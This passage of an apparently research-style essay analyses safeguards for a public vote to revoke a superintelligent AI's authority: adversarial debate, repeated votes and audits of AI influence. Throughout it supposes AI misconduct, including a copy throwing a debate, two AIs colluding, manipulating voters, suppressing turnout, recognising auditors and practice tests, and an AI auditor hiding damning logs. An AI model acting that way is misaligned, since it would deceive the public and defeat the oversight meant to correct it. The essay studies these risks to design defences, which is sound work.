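The truthful human then wins only 7 of 34 debates (21 per cent). The numbers are invented, but the concern is realistic because AI systems have already out-persuaded coached champion debaters.

Equal limits on length and speed would remove the advantage of making more claims. Advocates should also submit their main claims before the debate begins, because an advocate who cannot change her story has fewer ways to escape a refutation. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program that could not see the rest. With six pixels revealed, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4 per cent if the liar could leave its answer open. None of these rules would make a person as good at choosing arguments as a superintelligence.

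### When competing persuaders reveal more

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica study whether competition helps even when neither side cares about the truth. In their game, several persuaders choose which investigations to run, and a decision maker sees the results. Their best-known example, adapted to revocation, shows how competition can help.

Suppose that the probability of a genuine change of mind is 0.3 before the test, and that an assembly revokes if the evidence raises it to at least 0.5. An unopposed advocate for revocation can commission a study that always reports "genuine" when the change is genuine, and also reports it in three sevenths of the cases of temptation. The study then reports "genuine" with probability:

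0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of those reports are correct, which is just enough to persuade the assembly. Without anyone lying, it therefore revokes in 60 per cent of cases, although the change of mind is genuine in only 30 per cent. If the other side has an advocate who can commission her own study, she gains by separating the correct reports from the false ones, and each side keeps adding evidence until the assembly knows whether the change of mind is genuine. The assembly then revokes in exactly the 30 per cent of cases where it should.

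Gentzkow and Kamenica show that, in their model, more competition among persuaders never reduces the information they reveal and tends to increase it. This holds whether the persuaders stop colluding, more of them take part, or their interests become more opposed. The result requires that any persuader can add evidence without the others' cooperation. If the AI owns the only sensors, the advocate for revocation cannot commission a study of what they recorded, and adding an opponent may achieve little. Separate inspections and shared access to the archive therefore matter as much to a debate as the advocates' skill.

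The model also assumes that persuaders report their results honestly and that the decision maker interprets them using Bayes' theorem. It doesn't cover an advocate who uses jargon or flattery to make people misread the evidence.

### Choosing the advocates

Nobody seems to have tested which advocates would work best in a revocation decision. The main options differ in who selects the advocates, how evenly matched they would be, and how easily they could collude.

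| Advocates | Who selects them | Match in ability | Risk of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people or human teams | Supporters of each side | Close | Bribes or threats |
| The AI under review and a person | Opponents of the AI select the person | Very unequal | Bribes or threats to the person |
| The AI under review and another developer's AI | Whoever controls or approves the second AI | Unknown | A bargain between the two AIs |
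| Two copies of the AI under review | Nobody has to choose | Equal | Shared aims |

The obvious way to make the advocates equal is to use copies of the same AI, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. But the copy arguing for revocation may want the superintelligence to keep its authority. It could lose deliberately by making a respectable case that leaves out the most damaging fact. The members would think the debate was fair and trust its result more than they would trust a single adviser. The copies may also share a false belief, which neither would challenge.

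An AI from another developer is less likely to share the aims or mistakes of the AI under review. But it might exaggerate the case for revocation if its developer hopes to take over the vacant role. The two systems might also reach an agreement, because the debate is zero-sum only if nothing outside it can change what winning is worth. Suppose that keeping its authority is worth 100 to the AI under review, and that winning the debate is worth 10 to its opponent. Both would gain if the opponent lost on purpose in exchange for something they each value at between 10 and 100, such as a later share of the authority.

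Human advocates can collude too, but people understand human motives better and have long experience of adversarial trials. The states that lost laboratories could choose the team arguing for revocation, and the treaty's supporters could choose the team arguing for retention. Each assembly should have its own pair of teams, as with the briefing teams. The AI would give both sides its written case before isolation begins, so the revocation team could consult outside experts and search for errors.

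Organisers could test for collusion by planting known errors in a practice case and checking whether the opposing advocate exposes them. This would catch a lazy or bribed human more reliably than a superintelligence, which might recognise the practice case and collude only in the real debate. Rewarding any outsider who finds a serious error that both advocates missed would also help, provided that the organisers accept submissions before isolation begins.

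### Questions without an answer key

The experiments with human judges used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure accuracy. A decision to revoke the AI's authority also depends on values. Even if everyone agreed that removing the AI would raise the yearly risk of war from 1 to 3 per cent, some people would accept the extra risk to govern themselves and others would not. Both sides could be honest, in which case the difficulty of defending a lie would not help either of them. Irving and colleagues recognise that someone could believe debate works for simple factual questions and still doubt that it works for complex moral ones.

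The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues is the closest test, although the judge was an AI model. In debates where both sides argued at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models debated and whatever they argued. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs largely determined its verdicts. When they told the advocates a judge's views in advance and let them choose a side, the advocates often preferred the side the judge already favoured. If advocates in an assembly could do the same, members might hear two versions of what they already thought. Organisers should therefore assign the sides, even though Irving and colleagues preferred to let advocates choose so that nobody had to defend a lie.

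Debate can still improve a decision about values by correcting the facts behind it. A member who wants to revoke because the AI closed a laboratory they believe was harmless may reconsider on learning that it was dangerous, and one who fears a war may learn that human inspectors could prevent it. An advocate can also point out that a member's reasons would justify something the member rejects. The assembly could first vote on the disputed facts, such as whether the laboratories were dangerous or whether the AI hid any records, and then discuss without the advocates what to do.

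Different voting rules would suit the two stages. Weighting votes by confidence may be reasonable for questions of fact if confident judges are more often right, as they were after the debates in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments. It would be hard to justify for the final decision, because a person who feels strongly about self-government has no greater right to it than one who hesitates. Confidence weighting would also give advocates a reason to make their supporters more certain, and the lone consultant made judges more certain without making them more accurate.

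## Requiring repeated consent over time

A verdict reached after one good debate may not last, even if advocates expose errors in each other's arguments. The fourth safeguard is therefore to require repeated votes. If one assembly favoured revocation, the AI would lose its authority only if other assemblies all agreed months or years later.

### Why waiting might help

In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) considers decisions in which people prefer something different when the time comes to act than they did beforehand. His examples include scratching, procrastinating, panicking, and attempting suicide. The change alone doesn't show which preference people should follow, because they may have learned something in the meantime.

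Time can help to separate the two cases. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2007) says that emotions tend to have a "short half-life", so almost any obstacle to acting at once could counter their influence. Public authorities rely on this when they make people wait before important decisions. Elster adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, perhaps because they lack the means. A constitution could give a whole population a way to do so.

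The usual illustration is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore any unlawful commands the kings may later give. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One answer is that the ship eventually sails out of earshot, and Ulysses then thanks the crew for disobeying him. A delay before revocation similarly relies on the public recovering its judgment, which requires the influence to stop.

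Delay also works only against some passions. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, distinguishes sudden impulses from standing passions, such as a majority's prejudice against a minority. Second chambers and slow amendment procedures restrain impulses, but a prejudice outlasts the wait. A delay could protect the weapons treaty from anger after a bad winter, but not from lasting hostility to being governed by a machine. Such hostility may in any case be a considered view.

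The founders may not have been calm either. Elster discusses the idea that a constitution is a chain "imposed by Peter when sober on Peter when drunk", and objects that people usually write constitutions during or just after a crisis. If humanity gave the AI its authority in a panic about war, the later wish to revoke it may be the sober one. By 2000 Elster had also come to doubt that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others", which he considers too stark but close to the truth. He points out that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears.

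After a few decades, most people living under the AI would be people who had never agreed to the precommitment. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can allow an earlier convention to pre-empt the consent of later generations. A delay is easier to defend than a prohibition because it still lets the people alive now make the final decision. That defence weakens as the delay grows, since some of them will die before it ends.

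### Constitutions that require two decisions

Several countries require parliament to vote on a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Under the version of Sweden's *Instrument of Government* (1974) in force in 2023, parliament has to pass the amendment in identical wording both times, each by a simple majority. Section 73 of the *Constitution of Finland* (1999) lets a simple majority put an amendment on hold until after the election, but the new parliament then needs two thirds of the votes cast to adopt it. Section 88 of Denmark's Constitutional Act of 1953 adds a referendum to the two parliamentary votes.

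In *How Difficult Should it be to Amend Constitutional Laws?*, Ekeli compares two proposals that would take longer, his own and one by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for the United States.

| Rule | First approval | Next step | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Majority in parliament | General election | Majority in the new parliament |
| Finland | Majority in parliament | General election | Two thirds in the new parliament |
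| Denmark | Majority in parliament, with the government's support | General election and a majority in the new parliament | Referendum within six months, with a majority of voters and 40% of the electorate in favour |
| Ackerman's proposal | Re-elected president proposes, two thirds of Congress agree | Majority of voters at the next presidential election | Majority of voters at the following one, four years later |
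| Ekeli's proposal | Majority in parliament | General election, and a second majority at least a year after the first | Referendum a year later, and another after two more years if a third of legislators demand it |

The Nordic rules do more to give voters a say than to let tempers cool. Sweden normally requires nine months between the submission of an amendment and the election, but the two votes can be only a few months apart. The AI or its rivals could also try to sway voters in the election. The requirement of identical wording is still worth copying, because without it someone could change the question between votes and claim that people had answered the same one twice.

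Ackerman calls his four-year gap a "test of time". He hopes it will stop politicians from exploiting a moment of enthusiasm, and argues that most of them cannot calculate their own advantage four or eight years ahead. A superintelligence might be able to calculate its advantage that far ahead.

Finland also has a way around the delay. If five sixths of the votes cast declare an amendment urgent, the sitting parliament can adopt it by a two-thirds majority without waiting for an election. This means 34 of the 200 members can block the urgent procedure. Finland used it in 2018 to give its intelligence services wider access to private communications. A revocation test would need something similar in case the AI became dangerous during the wait, but anyone who could convince people that there was an emergency could then avoid the delay.

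### How often the second decision differs

No one seems to have published a count of how often a second decision reverses the first. Even a low number would be hard to interpret, because legislators who expect to lose the second vote may never hold the first. Elster (1995) calls this kind of pressure from a later decision a downstream constraint. The framers of the US Constitution, for example, had to consider the interests of the states that would ratify it.

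When a second vote reverses the first, legislators may have learned from experience or changed tactics. In March 2004, the Massachusetts legislature voted 105 to 92 for an amendment that would have banned same-sex marriage and created civil unions. The state's constitution required a second vote by the next legislature, which rejected the amendment by 157 to 39 in September 2005. Same-sex couples had begun to marry in the meantime, and some legislators said they had seen no harm in it. But some opponents of same-sex marriage also changed their votes, because they disliked civil unions and hoped for a stricter amendment.

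In 1939, two successive Danish parliaments approved a new constitution, and about 92 per cent of those who voted in the referendum supported it. It still failed because turnout was low. Its supporters made up only about 44.5 per cent of the electorate, and the rule at the time required 45. Few Danes had voted against it, so the failure is poor evidence that they had changed their minds. The AI could block a revocation in the same way, without changing anyone's view of it, by encouraging people who favour revocation to stay at home.

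### Waiting periods for assisted dying

Laws on assisted dying apply the same idea to individuals. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act requires a patient to make two oral requests to a doctor, at least 15 days apart, and a written request. Austria normally requires twelve weeks between the first medical consultation and the formal declaration that gives access to the drug, but only two weeks if the patient is in the final phase of a terminal illness.

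Legislators have often shortened the waiting periods for assisted dying for the people with the least time. Since 2020, Oregon has exempted patients whom doctors expect to die before its 15-day wait ends. Canada's 2016 law required ten days of reflection, but in 2021 parliament removed this requirement for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. For everyone else, it introduced a minimum of 90 days for the assessment. A long wait mostly harms people whose wish is genuine, and it would likewise mostly harm people who had good reason to take power back from an AI.

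These laws provide little evidence about changes of mind. About a third of the people who receive a prescription in Oregon never take the drug, but many of them die of their illness first, and some may have wanted it only as reassurance. All of them had already completed the waiting period, so the figure leaves out anyone who reconsidered because of the wait.

### The same people or new ones

An organiser could ask the original assembly again or draw a new one by lottery. Asking the same people shows directly whether anyone has changed their mind, but pride may keep them from reversing their earlier decision. Elster (1995) describes how members of the French assembly of 1789 objected to letting the king delay laws but not block them, because they thought the assembly would be too vain to back down after a delay. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution met in secret for a similar reason.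 James Madison later explained that if they had committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to be consistent.

Secret ballots would reduce this problem, but the AI would still have months to try to manipulate a hundred people whose names it might know. Some members would also miss the second vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first three persuasion experiments five to ten months later, about 69 per cent responded. If 31 members of a 100-person assembly dropped out, their absence could decide the result.

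New members have no earlier vote to defend, and nobody knows their names in advance. But a new assembly may reach a different verdict only because of who happened to be selected. Suppose that 55 per cent of the public would favour revocation after deliberating, and that each assembly is a simple random sample of 100 people who decide by majority. One assembly would favour revocation about 82 per cent of the time, but three in a row would do so only about 55 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the public would favour it, the figures are 97 and 92 per cent.

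Requiring three new assemblies to agree therefore works partly like a supermajority rule. Ekeli prefers delays to supermajorities because a delay doesn't let a minority block what a majority wants after careful deliberation. To keep that advantage, the assemblies would have to be larger. With 400 members each, all three would favour revocation about 93 per cent of the time even if public support were only 55 per cent.

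The second vote should also follow a second deliberation. Much of the change in opinion at America in One Room had faded ten months later, so a survey of former members would partly measure how much they had forgotten. A sensible arrangement is to let new assemblies decide and to survey former members privately. If the former members still favour revocation but a new assembly rejects it, the organisers should find out what the new members heard before they arrived.

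### Three votes in a row

Suppose, as before, that 300 of 1,000 cases are genuine changes of mind and 700 are temptations. Each vote favours revocation with probability 0.9 in a genuine case and 0.2 in a case of temptation. If the votes are independent, the chances of passing all three are:

0.9³ = 0.729 for a genuine change of mind, and 0.2³ = 0.008 for a temptation

| Votes required in a row | Genuine changes that pass (of 300) | Temptations that pass (of 700) | Chance that a revocation is genuine |
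|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 2 | 243 | 28 | 90% |
| 3 | 219 | 6 | 98% |
| 4 | 197 | 1 | 99% |

The second vote provides most of the benefit, preventing 112 false revocations and adding 27 false retentions. The third prevents another 22 false revocations but adds 24 false retentions, so it is worth having only if a false revocation is somewhat worse than a false retention. A fourth would be worth having only if a false revocation were about five times as bad as a false retention.

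The calculation depends on the votes being independent, which is no easier to achieve than independence between assemblies that meet at the same time. If one persistent cause, such as a false report that nobody corrects, determines the outcome of all three votes in cases of temptation, about 20 per cent of temptations pass all three, the same share as would pass a single vote. If genuine changes still have to pass three independent votes, the chance that a revocation is genuine falls to 61 per cent, below the 66 per cent for one vote, because the extra votes reject some genuine changes and stop no temptations. If the persistent cause operates in only half of the cases of temptation, about 10 per cent of temptations pass and the chance that a revocation is genuine is 75 per cent.

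Repeated votes also help the AI more than its rivals. Rivals who want to manufacture a revocation have to win all three votes, while the AI has to win only one, unless the rule instead requires repeated votes to renew its authority. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of securing a "retain" verdict at each vote, regardless of what people think. A genuine change of mind then passes one vote with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, but all three with probability 0.63³ ≈ 0.25.

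### How far apart to hold the votes

Measurements of how quickly AI persuasion fades give some idea of how long to wait. In the follow-up to the debater and canvasser experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. If it faded at a constant rate, its half-life was:

10 × ln 2 / ln(12.9 / 1.9) ≈ 3.6 months

The margin of error is wide enough that the remaining effect could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which would put the half-life between about two and five months. Hackenburg and colleagues also had not registered their plan for this follow-up in advance.

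A half-life of 3.6 months would leave 83 per cent of the effect after one month, but in the earlier *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36 to 42 per cent remained. If people kept losing 60 per cent of the effect every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet the later follow-up still found an effect. The two studies used different models and participants, which may explain part of the conflict. Influence may also fade quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, an effect that fell by 60 per cent in the first month and then halved about every six months would match both results.

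| Wait | 3.6-month half-life | 60% lost every month | Fast, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% remains | 40% | 40% |
| 3 months | 56% | 6% | 32% |
| 6 months | 32% | 0.4% | 23% |
| 10 months | 15% | 0.01% | 15% |

A three-month gap would remove nearly all the influence in one column and less than half in another, so the organisers should not rely on any single rate. A gap of about a year seems more cautious, but three votes would then take two years, during which people who had genuinely changed their minds would still be living under the AI. The measurements come from short conversations about ordinary policies, and anger about a closed laboratory may fade at a different rate, especially for people who lost their jobs there.

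### Renewed contact and stable opinions

All of these figures assume that the persuasion stops after one conversation, but a governing AI can simply have another. Suppose that a monthly conversation moves opinion 10 points towards keeping the AI, and that people retain 40 per cent of the accumulated effect from one month to the next. The effect after each conversation is:

10, then 0.4 × 10 + 10 = 14, then 0.4 × 14 + 10 = 15.6, and so on

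If monthly conversations each add 10 points to the shift in opinion, and people retain 40 per cent of the accumulated shift each month, the total levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points, where each month's loss equals the new 10 points. After that, waiting longer between votes makes no difference. If people retained 83 per cent each month, the total would level off near 59 points, though opinions would probably stop moving long before that. No experiment has yet measured how the effects of repeated conversations combine.

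The timing of the vote would still matter. The accumulated effect would have dropped to about 6.7 points just before each new conversation. If average support for revocation would otherwise be 60, as in the isolation example, it would be about 53 just before a conversation and 43 immediately after. Revocation requires more than 50, so whoever chose the date could determine the outcome. The precommitment should fix the dates in advance and ban campaigning by the AI and its rivals for at least a month before each vote. Complete silence is hard to imagine, because the AI would still have to issue orders and give reasons for them.

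Rivals can prolong a temptation in the same way. If a competing developer publishes a new story about the closed laboratories every week, people's anger may never fade, and after two years it would look like a settled conviction.

Repeated votes test whether an opinion is stable, as a genuine change of mind must be, but a manipulated opinion can be stable too. A manipulator could start years before the first vote and shift opinion too slowly for anyone to notice. By the first vote, people would have defended the opinion to their friends and made plans that depended on it, so it might last even if the manipulator stopped.

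Agreement between votes is better evidence if circumstances changed between them. Support for revocation that lasted through both a frightening year and a calm one is less likely to be a reaction to fear. Support for the AI would be stronger evidence if it lasted through a long period in which people had little contact with the AI. If people heard the same messages throughout, three identical verdicts might only show that the messages were still persuading them.

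## Auditing the channels of influence

The fifth safeguard is an audit meant to find out what shaped the verdicts. It traces each influence channel, meaning any way the AI can affect what the deciders believe, want or are asked. No one seems to have audited all these channels together, but researchers have studied several of them on social media and chat services.

### From the classroom to the count

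No standard list of channels exists, so the one below is a proposal. It runs from years before the vote to the count itself.

| Channel | How the AI could use it | Record an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling and media | Choose what children learn and which news people see | Dated copies of lessons and news feeds, and the rules that ranked the news |
| Personal assistants | Tell each user something different | Complete logs for each user, and every change to the assistant's instructions |
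| Experts and staff | Advise them for years, or promote those who agree with it | Their use of AI, funding and appointments |
| Material benefits | Improve services just before a vote | Dates and places of payments, repairs and closures, and the plans for them |
| Wording of the question | Suggest a phrase that favours one answer | Every draft, and who proposed each change |
| Evidence file | Leave out inconvenient records | The source of each document, raw measurements, and a list of rejected documents |
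| Translation and transcripts | Soften a criticism or drop a sentence | Sound recordings in the original languages |
| Selection software | Favour panels that contain its supporters | The code, the population register and the public random digits |
| Tallying | Change the totals | Paper ballots |

The later channels are the easiest to audit. People can recount a few hundred paper ballots in an evening, and independent teams can rerun the selection software, but nobody can repeat ten years of schooling to check how it shaped opinion. The early channels probably matter more, because they reach everyone and give opinions time to settle. The precommitment should therefore require these records from the day the AI receives its authority, and require the AI's rivals to keep similar ones.

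If the AI reopens a popular laboratory a month before the vote, the timing looks suspicious, but the AI may have planned it years earlier. An auditor could check this if the AI had to publish its plans in advance and explain any departure from them. To test whether the wording of the question affects the result, the auditor could ask one random sample whether to "end treaty enforcement" and another whether to "return treaty enforcement to human inspectors", then compare their answers.

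### Logs and provenance

The most direct method is to read what the AI sent. Logs show who received each message, and provenance records show where a document came from and who changed it. The organisers could publish a digital fingerprint of the logs every day, which is a short code computed from their contents. If someone later altered a word, the code would no longer match. A fingerprint can't show that the logs were complete, so people's own devices should keep separate copies of the messages.

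The auditor needs a log for each user because assistants already adapt to the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes 7,500 conversations with scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. GPT consistently accommodated the user's politics, while Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, a difference that an auditor would have missed by reading only the conservatives' logs.

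Test accounts are a poor substitute for real logs. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a model infers what kind of person is asking from the standard questions that researchers use, and its answers shift when that inference changes. A superintelligence would be better than current models at recognising an auditor.

Real logs raise problems of privacy and scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. AI models rated and summarised the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. About 0.076 per cent had a severe potential to distort beliefs, most often because the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already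 thought.

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so their method would miss an assistant that changed someone's mind over many months. An audit of a governing AI would have to link each person's conversations, which would create an archive that a government could abuse. Relying on complaints instead wouldn't work, because people rarely notice inaccurate claims, and users rated the conversations flagged by Sharma and colleagues more favorably than average.

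### Opinions recorded before the grant

A second method compares people's opinions with those they held before the AI took power, but opinions change anyway. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss attempts to estimate the "natural shifts" that people would have gone through without an AI system. They point out that the alternative to a social media feed isn't obvious. It could be posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

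*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) shows how such a comparison works when conditions are favourable. It uses a statistical model to predict how much political content people would have seen if Facebook had not changed its feed, and then calculates:

effect = observed amount − predicted amount

In 2016, Facebook made a change intended to promote personal posts, but it led pages to produce more political content.

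A prediction of what would have happened without the AI is only as reliable as the information behind it, such as the time of year and how active users are overall. A governing AI would have affected almost everything an auditor might use. Suppose 60 per cent of people would have favoured revocation under given conditions before the AI was granted authority, and 48 per cent do now. If the auditor predicts that support would have fallen to 57 per cent without the AI, they attribute 9 points of the fall to it. If they predict 50 per cent, they attribute 2. The auditor could justify either prediction by citing fading memories of the last war.

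Recording people's reasons as well as their opinions would help. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how they would want a system to affect them, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. Before the grant, citizens could state what would persuade them to keep the AI in power. Someone might accept ten years without a secret weapons programme as a good reason, but not her fondness for her assistant. Auditors could compare the reasons people later give with these statements. The method would lose its value as the original citizens die, because people born after the grant would have no earlier statements to compare.

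### Randomised exposure

The third method is an experiment in which bodies are chosen by lottery to receive the AI's arguments or not. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in other respects, so the difference between their votes estimates the effect of the arguments.

Suppose that ten assemblies of 100 members take part, and five of them receive the AI's case. In a private vote, 48 per cent of the unexposed members favour revocation, compared with 40 per cent of the exposed members. The estimated effect is 8 points towards retention. If all 1,000 members made up their minds independently, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, would be:

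√(0.48 × 0.52/500 + 0.40 × 0.60/500) ≈ 0.031

The 95 per cent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, so the effect would lie between 2 and 14 points. But members of an assembly talk to one another for weeks, which makes their votes alike. If the correlation between two members of the same assembly is only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 ≈ 6

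The standard error rises to 7.6 points and the confidence interval runs from −7 to 23, so the experiment can't show that the AI had an effect. With only ten assemblies, the interval should be wider still. Matching the precision of 1,000 independent people would take about 60 assemblies.

Testing the AI's case on people who are not deciding anything and don't discuss it with each other would cost less. With 10,000 of them, the margin of error would be about two points, and the deciding assemblies could remain unexposed to the AI's case. However, this test would not measure the effect of members persuading one another.

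The AI may also have produced an 8-point effect by giving people good reasons, so the effect does not prove manipulation. A third group could read the same facts in a plain document. Akbulut and colleagues used a similar comparison group in their manipulation experiments. That group read cards that also favoured one side, so one-sidedness alone cannot explain any difference between them and the people who talked with the AI.

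### When everyone has already been exposed

A more serious weakness of randomised exposure is that it measures only what the new arguments add. Suppose, as in the isolation example, years under the AI had already lowered support for revocation by 12 points in every assembly. The experiment would still measure an effect of 8 points, although the AI's total effect on the exposed assemblies would be 20 points.

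An experiment shows that earlier exposure to an influence can hide its effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had not been using the algorithm, switching it on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among people who already used it, switching it off had no comparable effect, even though this group was three times as large.

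This is probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after it was turned off. If Gauthier and colleagues had studied only existing users, they might have concluded that the algorithm had no political influence. An auditor of a governing superintelligence might have only existing users to study.

Some influences don't last in this way. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), showing people fewer hostile political posts lowered their anger by about 5 points while they used the feed, but the experiment found no significant effect on their emotions afterwards. Therefore, if removing an AI's messages changes nothing, an auditor can't tell whether the messages had no effect or a permanent one.

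Comparing individuals can also miss changes in how a society argues. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made political debate less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the leaders they followed. The effect was visible only when the researchers studied the whole network. Seven weeks may also be too short, since the University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities could take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

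The remedy is to keep some people unexposed to the AI from the start. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily users whom Twitter had randomly chosen to keep on a feed without personalisation. A government could similarly choose by lot which regions get the AI's schools and assistants first. People in the later regions would still talk to friends in the earlier ones, which would make the AI's influence look smaller than it is. They would also lack direct experience of its services, so some of the difference in opinion between regions would come from ignorance rather than freedom from manipulation.

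### Criteria for manipulation

Even with perfect records, the auditor has to decide which influences were manipulative. Carroll and colleagues examine four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They review ways to measure each one and find difficulties with all of them.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path leads from the AI's actions, through people's beliefs, to its reward. An AI that values its mandate has such an incentive whenever people can vote to end that mandate. This criterion would therefore flag the AI from the first day, but it would not help the auditor decide which of its messages to worry about.

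Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that the AI can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. An auditor could test for this by changing the consequences of the behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. For example, the auditor could compare what the AI tells people who can vote with what it tells people who can't, or compare its messages before and after the organisers postpone a vote. If the AI increases its praise for the treaty only when talking to voters and only before votes, it is probably planning how that praise will affect the vote. A superintelligence could defeat these comparisons by telling everyone the same thing all the time.

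Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how the AI is trying to change them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a good but sometimes misleading indicator of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI as covertly steering users towards a hidden objective. That definition would not cover an AI that openly campaigned to keep its authority, however much it flattered people.

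As Akbulut and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An audit cannot use that criterion here, because judging harm requires a comparison with how people would have fared otherwise. The AI would argue that keeping it in power prevents a war, and if an auditor could settle that dispute, the assembly would be unnecessary.

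Of these criteria, evidence of planning is probably the most useful for deciding where to look. To judge what it finds, the auditor could use the definition of manipulation as influence by means that people would reject if they understood them. It could show a random sample of recipients how the AI chose a message and ask whether they object. Many people would probably object if the AI had tested fifty versions of a warning about war and sent each person the one most likely to frighten them. Someone the AI has won over might not object, so the auditor should also ask people from the late regions.

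### Judging messages by their effects

Christiano and Dai, who disagreed about protected deliberation, have also discussed how to filter manipulative messages. Christiano imagines automated systems that read most messages before he does and tell him their likely effects. If a manipulator can predict that a message will lead him to a conclusion for reasons he wouldn't endorse, an equally capable defender can predict it too.

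Dai asks how a filter could distinguish an ordinary conversation about morality from one that an AI had designed, perhaps over years, to convert Christiano to an ideology. He considers a filter that predicts what an honest Dai would say and flags anything unusual. But anyone who changed their mind in an unexpected direction would look suspicious and might keep quiet to avoid trouble, so moral progress would depend on the filters' predictions of what people would think.

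Christiano prefers to judge a message by its effect rather than by its speaker. Let X be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ the judgement they actually reach after reading the message. If the sender could predict which way the message would move X′, a defender who knows as much as the sender can treat X′ as weaker evidence about X and correct for the shift. An auditor who knew that the AI's case moved assemblies 8 points towards retention could, in principle, correct for that shift.

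The objection is that nobody can specify X. If ideal deliberators would also have moved 8 points after hearing the AI's evidence, correcting for the shift would cancel the effect of a good argument. Dai asks how a filter would calculate the distance from ideal deliberation, and adds that a false philosophical claim could fool both the person and the filter. Christiano accepts that no definition of the ideal process exists. He also thinks deliberation is probably something people do together, which makes the ideal even harder to describe.

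He suggests that a defender might notice a pattern even so. If an attacker thinks of several natural remarks and always makes the one that pushes furthest, each remark looks innocent, but the errors accumulate in one direction. An audit might find the pattern across users. If an assistant gives its opinion on 400 close questions about the AI's record and favours the AI in 240 of them, the result is four standard errors above an even split, which chance alone would almost never produce. But the auditor still has to judge whether the questions were close, because the AI may have a good record.

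Christiano recognises that the defender doesn't see the remarks the attacker considered and rejected, so it can't tell whether the discussion leans one way because of the attacker's choices or because the reasons favour that side. An audit could require the AI to keep its rejected drafts, although a superintelligence might choose its remarks without writing any drafts.

Christiano compares the problem to computer security and doesn't find it especially hard in principle, though he thinks it may be too hard for civilisation to cope with. His argument depends on a defender as capable as the attacker. Human auditors would be less capable than a superintelligence, and an AI that matched it would itself need auditing.

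### Who audits the auditor

Some dependence on AI tools is hard to avoid. One person would need more than 60 years of full-time work to read the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, at five minutes each. The researchers used a small Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the rest. The small model kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is a lenient standard, because a model's "none" counts as agreeing with a human's "mild".

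Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which develops Claude, so the company was partly auditing its own product with its own models. This is reasonable for research that others can criticise. But in a revocation, a copy of the AI under review that did the auditing could leave that AI's worst conversations out of the report.

People can audit more without AI than these numbers suggest. Reading a random sample of 2,000 conversations would take about 170 hours. If the AI tried to influence one conversation in ten, the sample would contain about 200 examples, though readers might not recognise them all. It would contain one or two examples of something that occurs in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. Shifting a whole population probably requires widespread influence, which a sample can find. Reversing an assembly's decision might require swaying only eleven members, so auditors should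 read the members' logs after the draw, with their consent.

The organisers could test the auditor by hiding known manipulations in the logs. If they plant 100 and the auditor finds 80, the detection rate is 80 per cent. If the auditor also finds 40 real manipulations, the likely total of real ones is 40 / 0.8 = 50. This assumes that the real ones are as easy to find as the planted ones. A superintelligence's manipulations would probably be harder, so the true number could be much higher.

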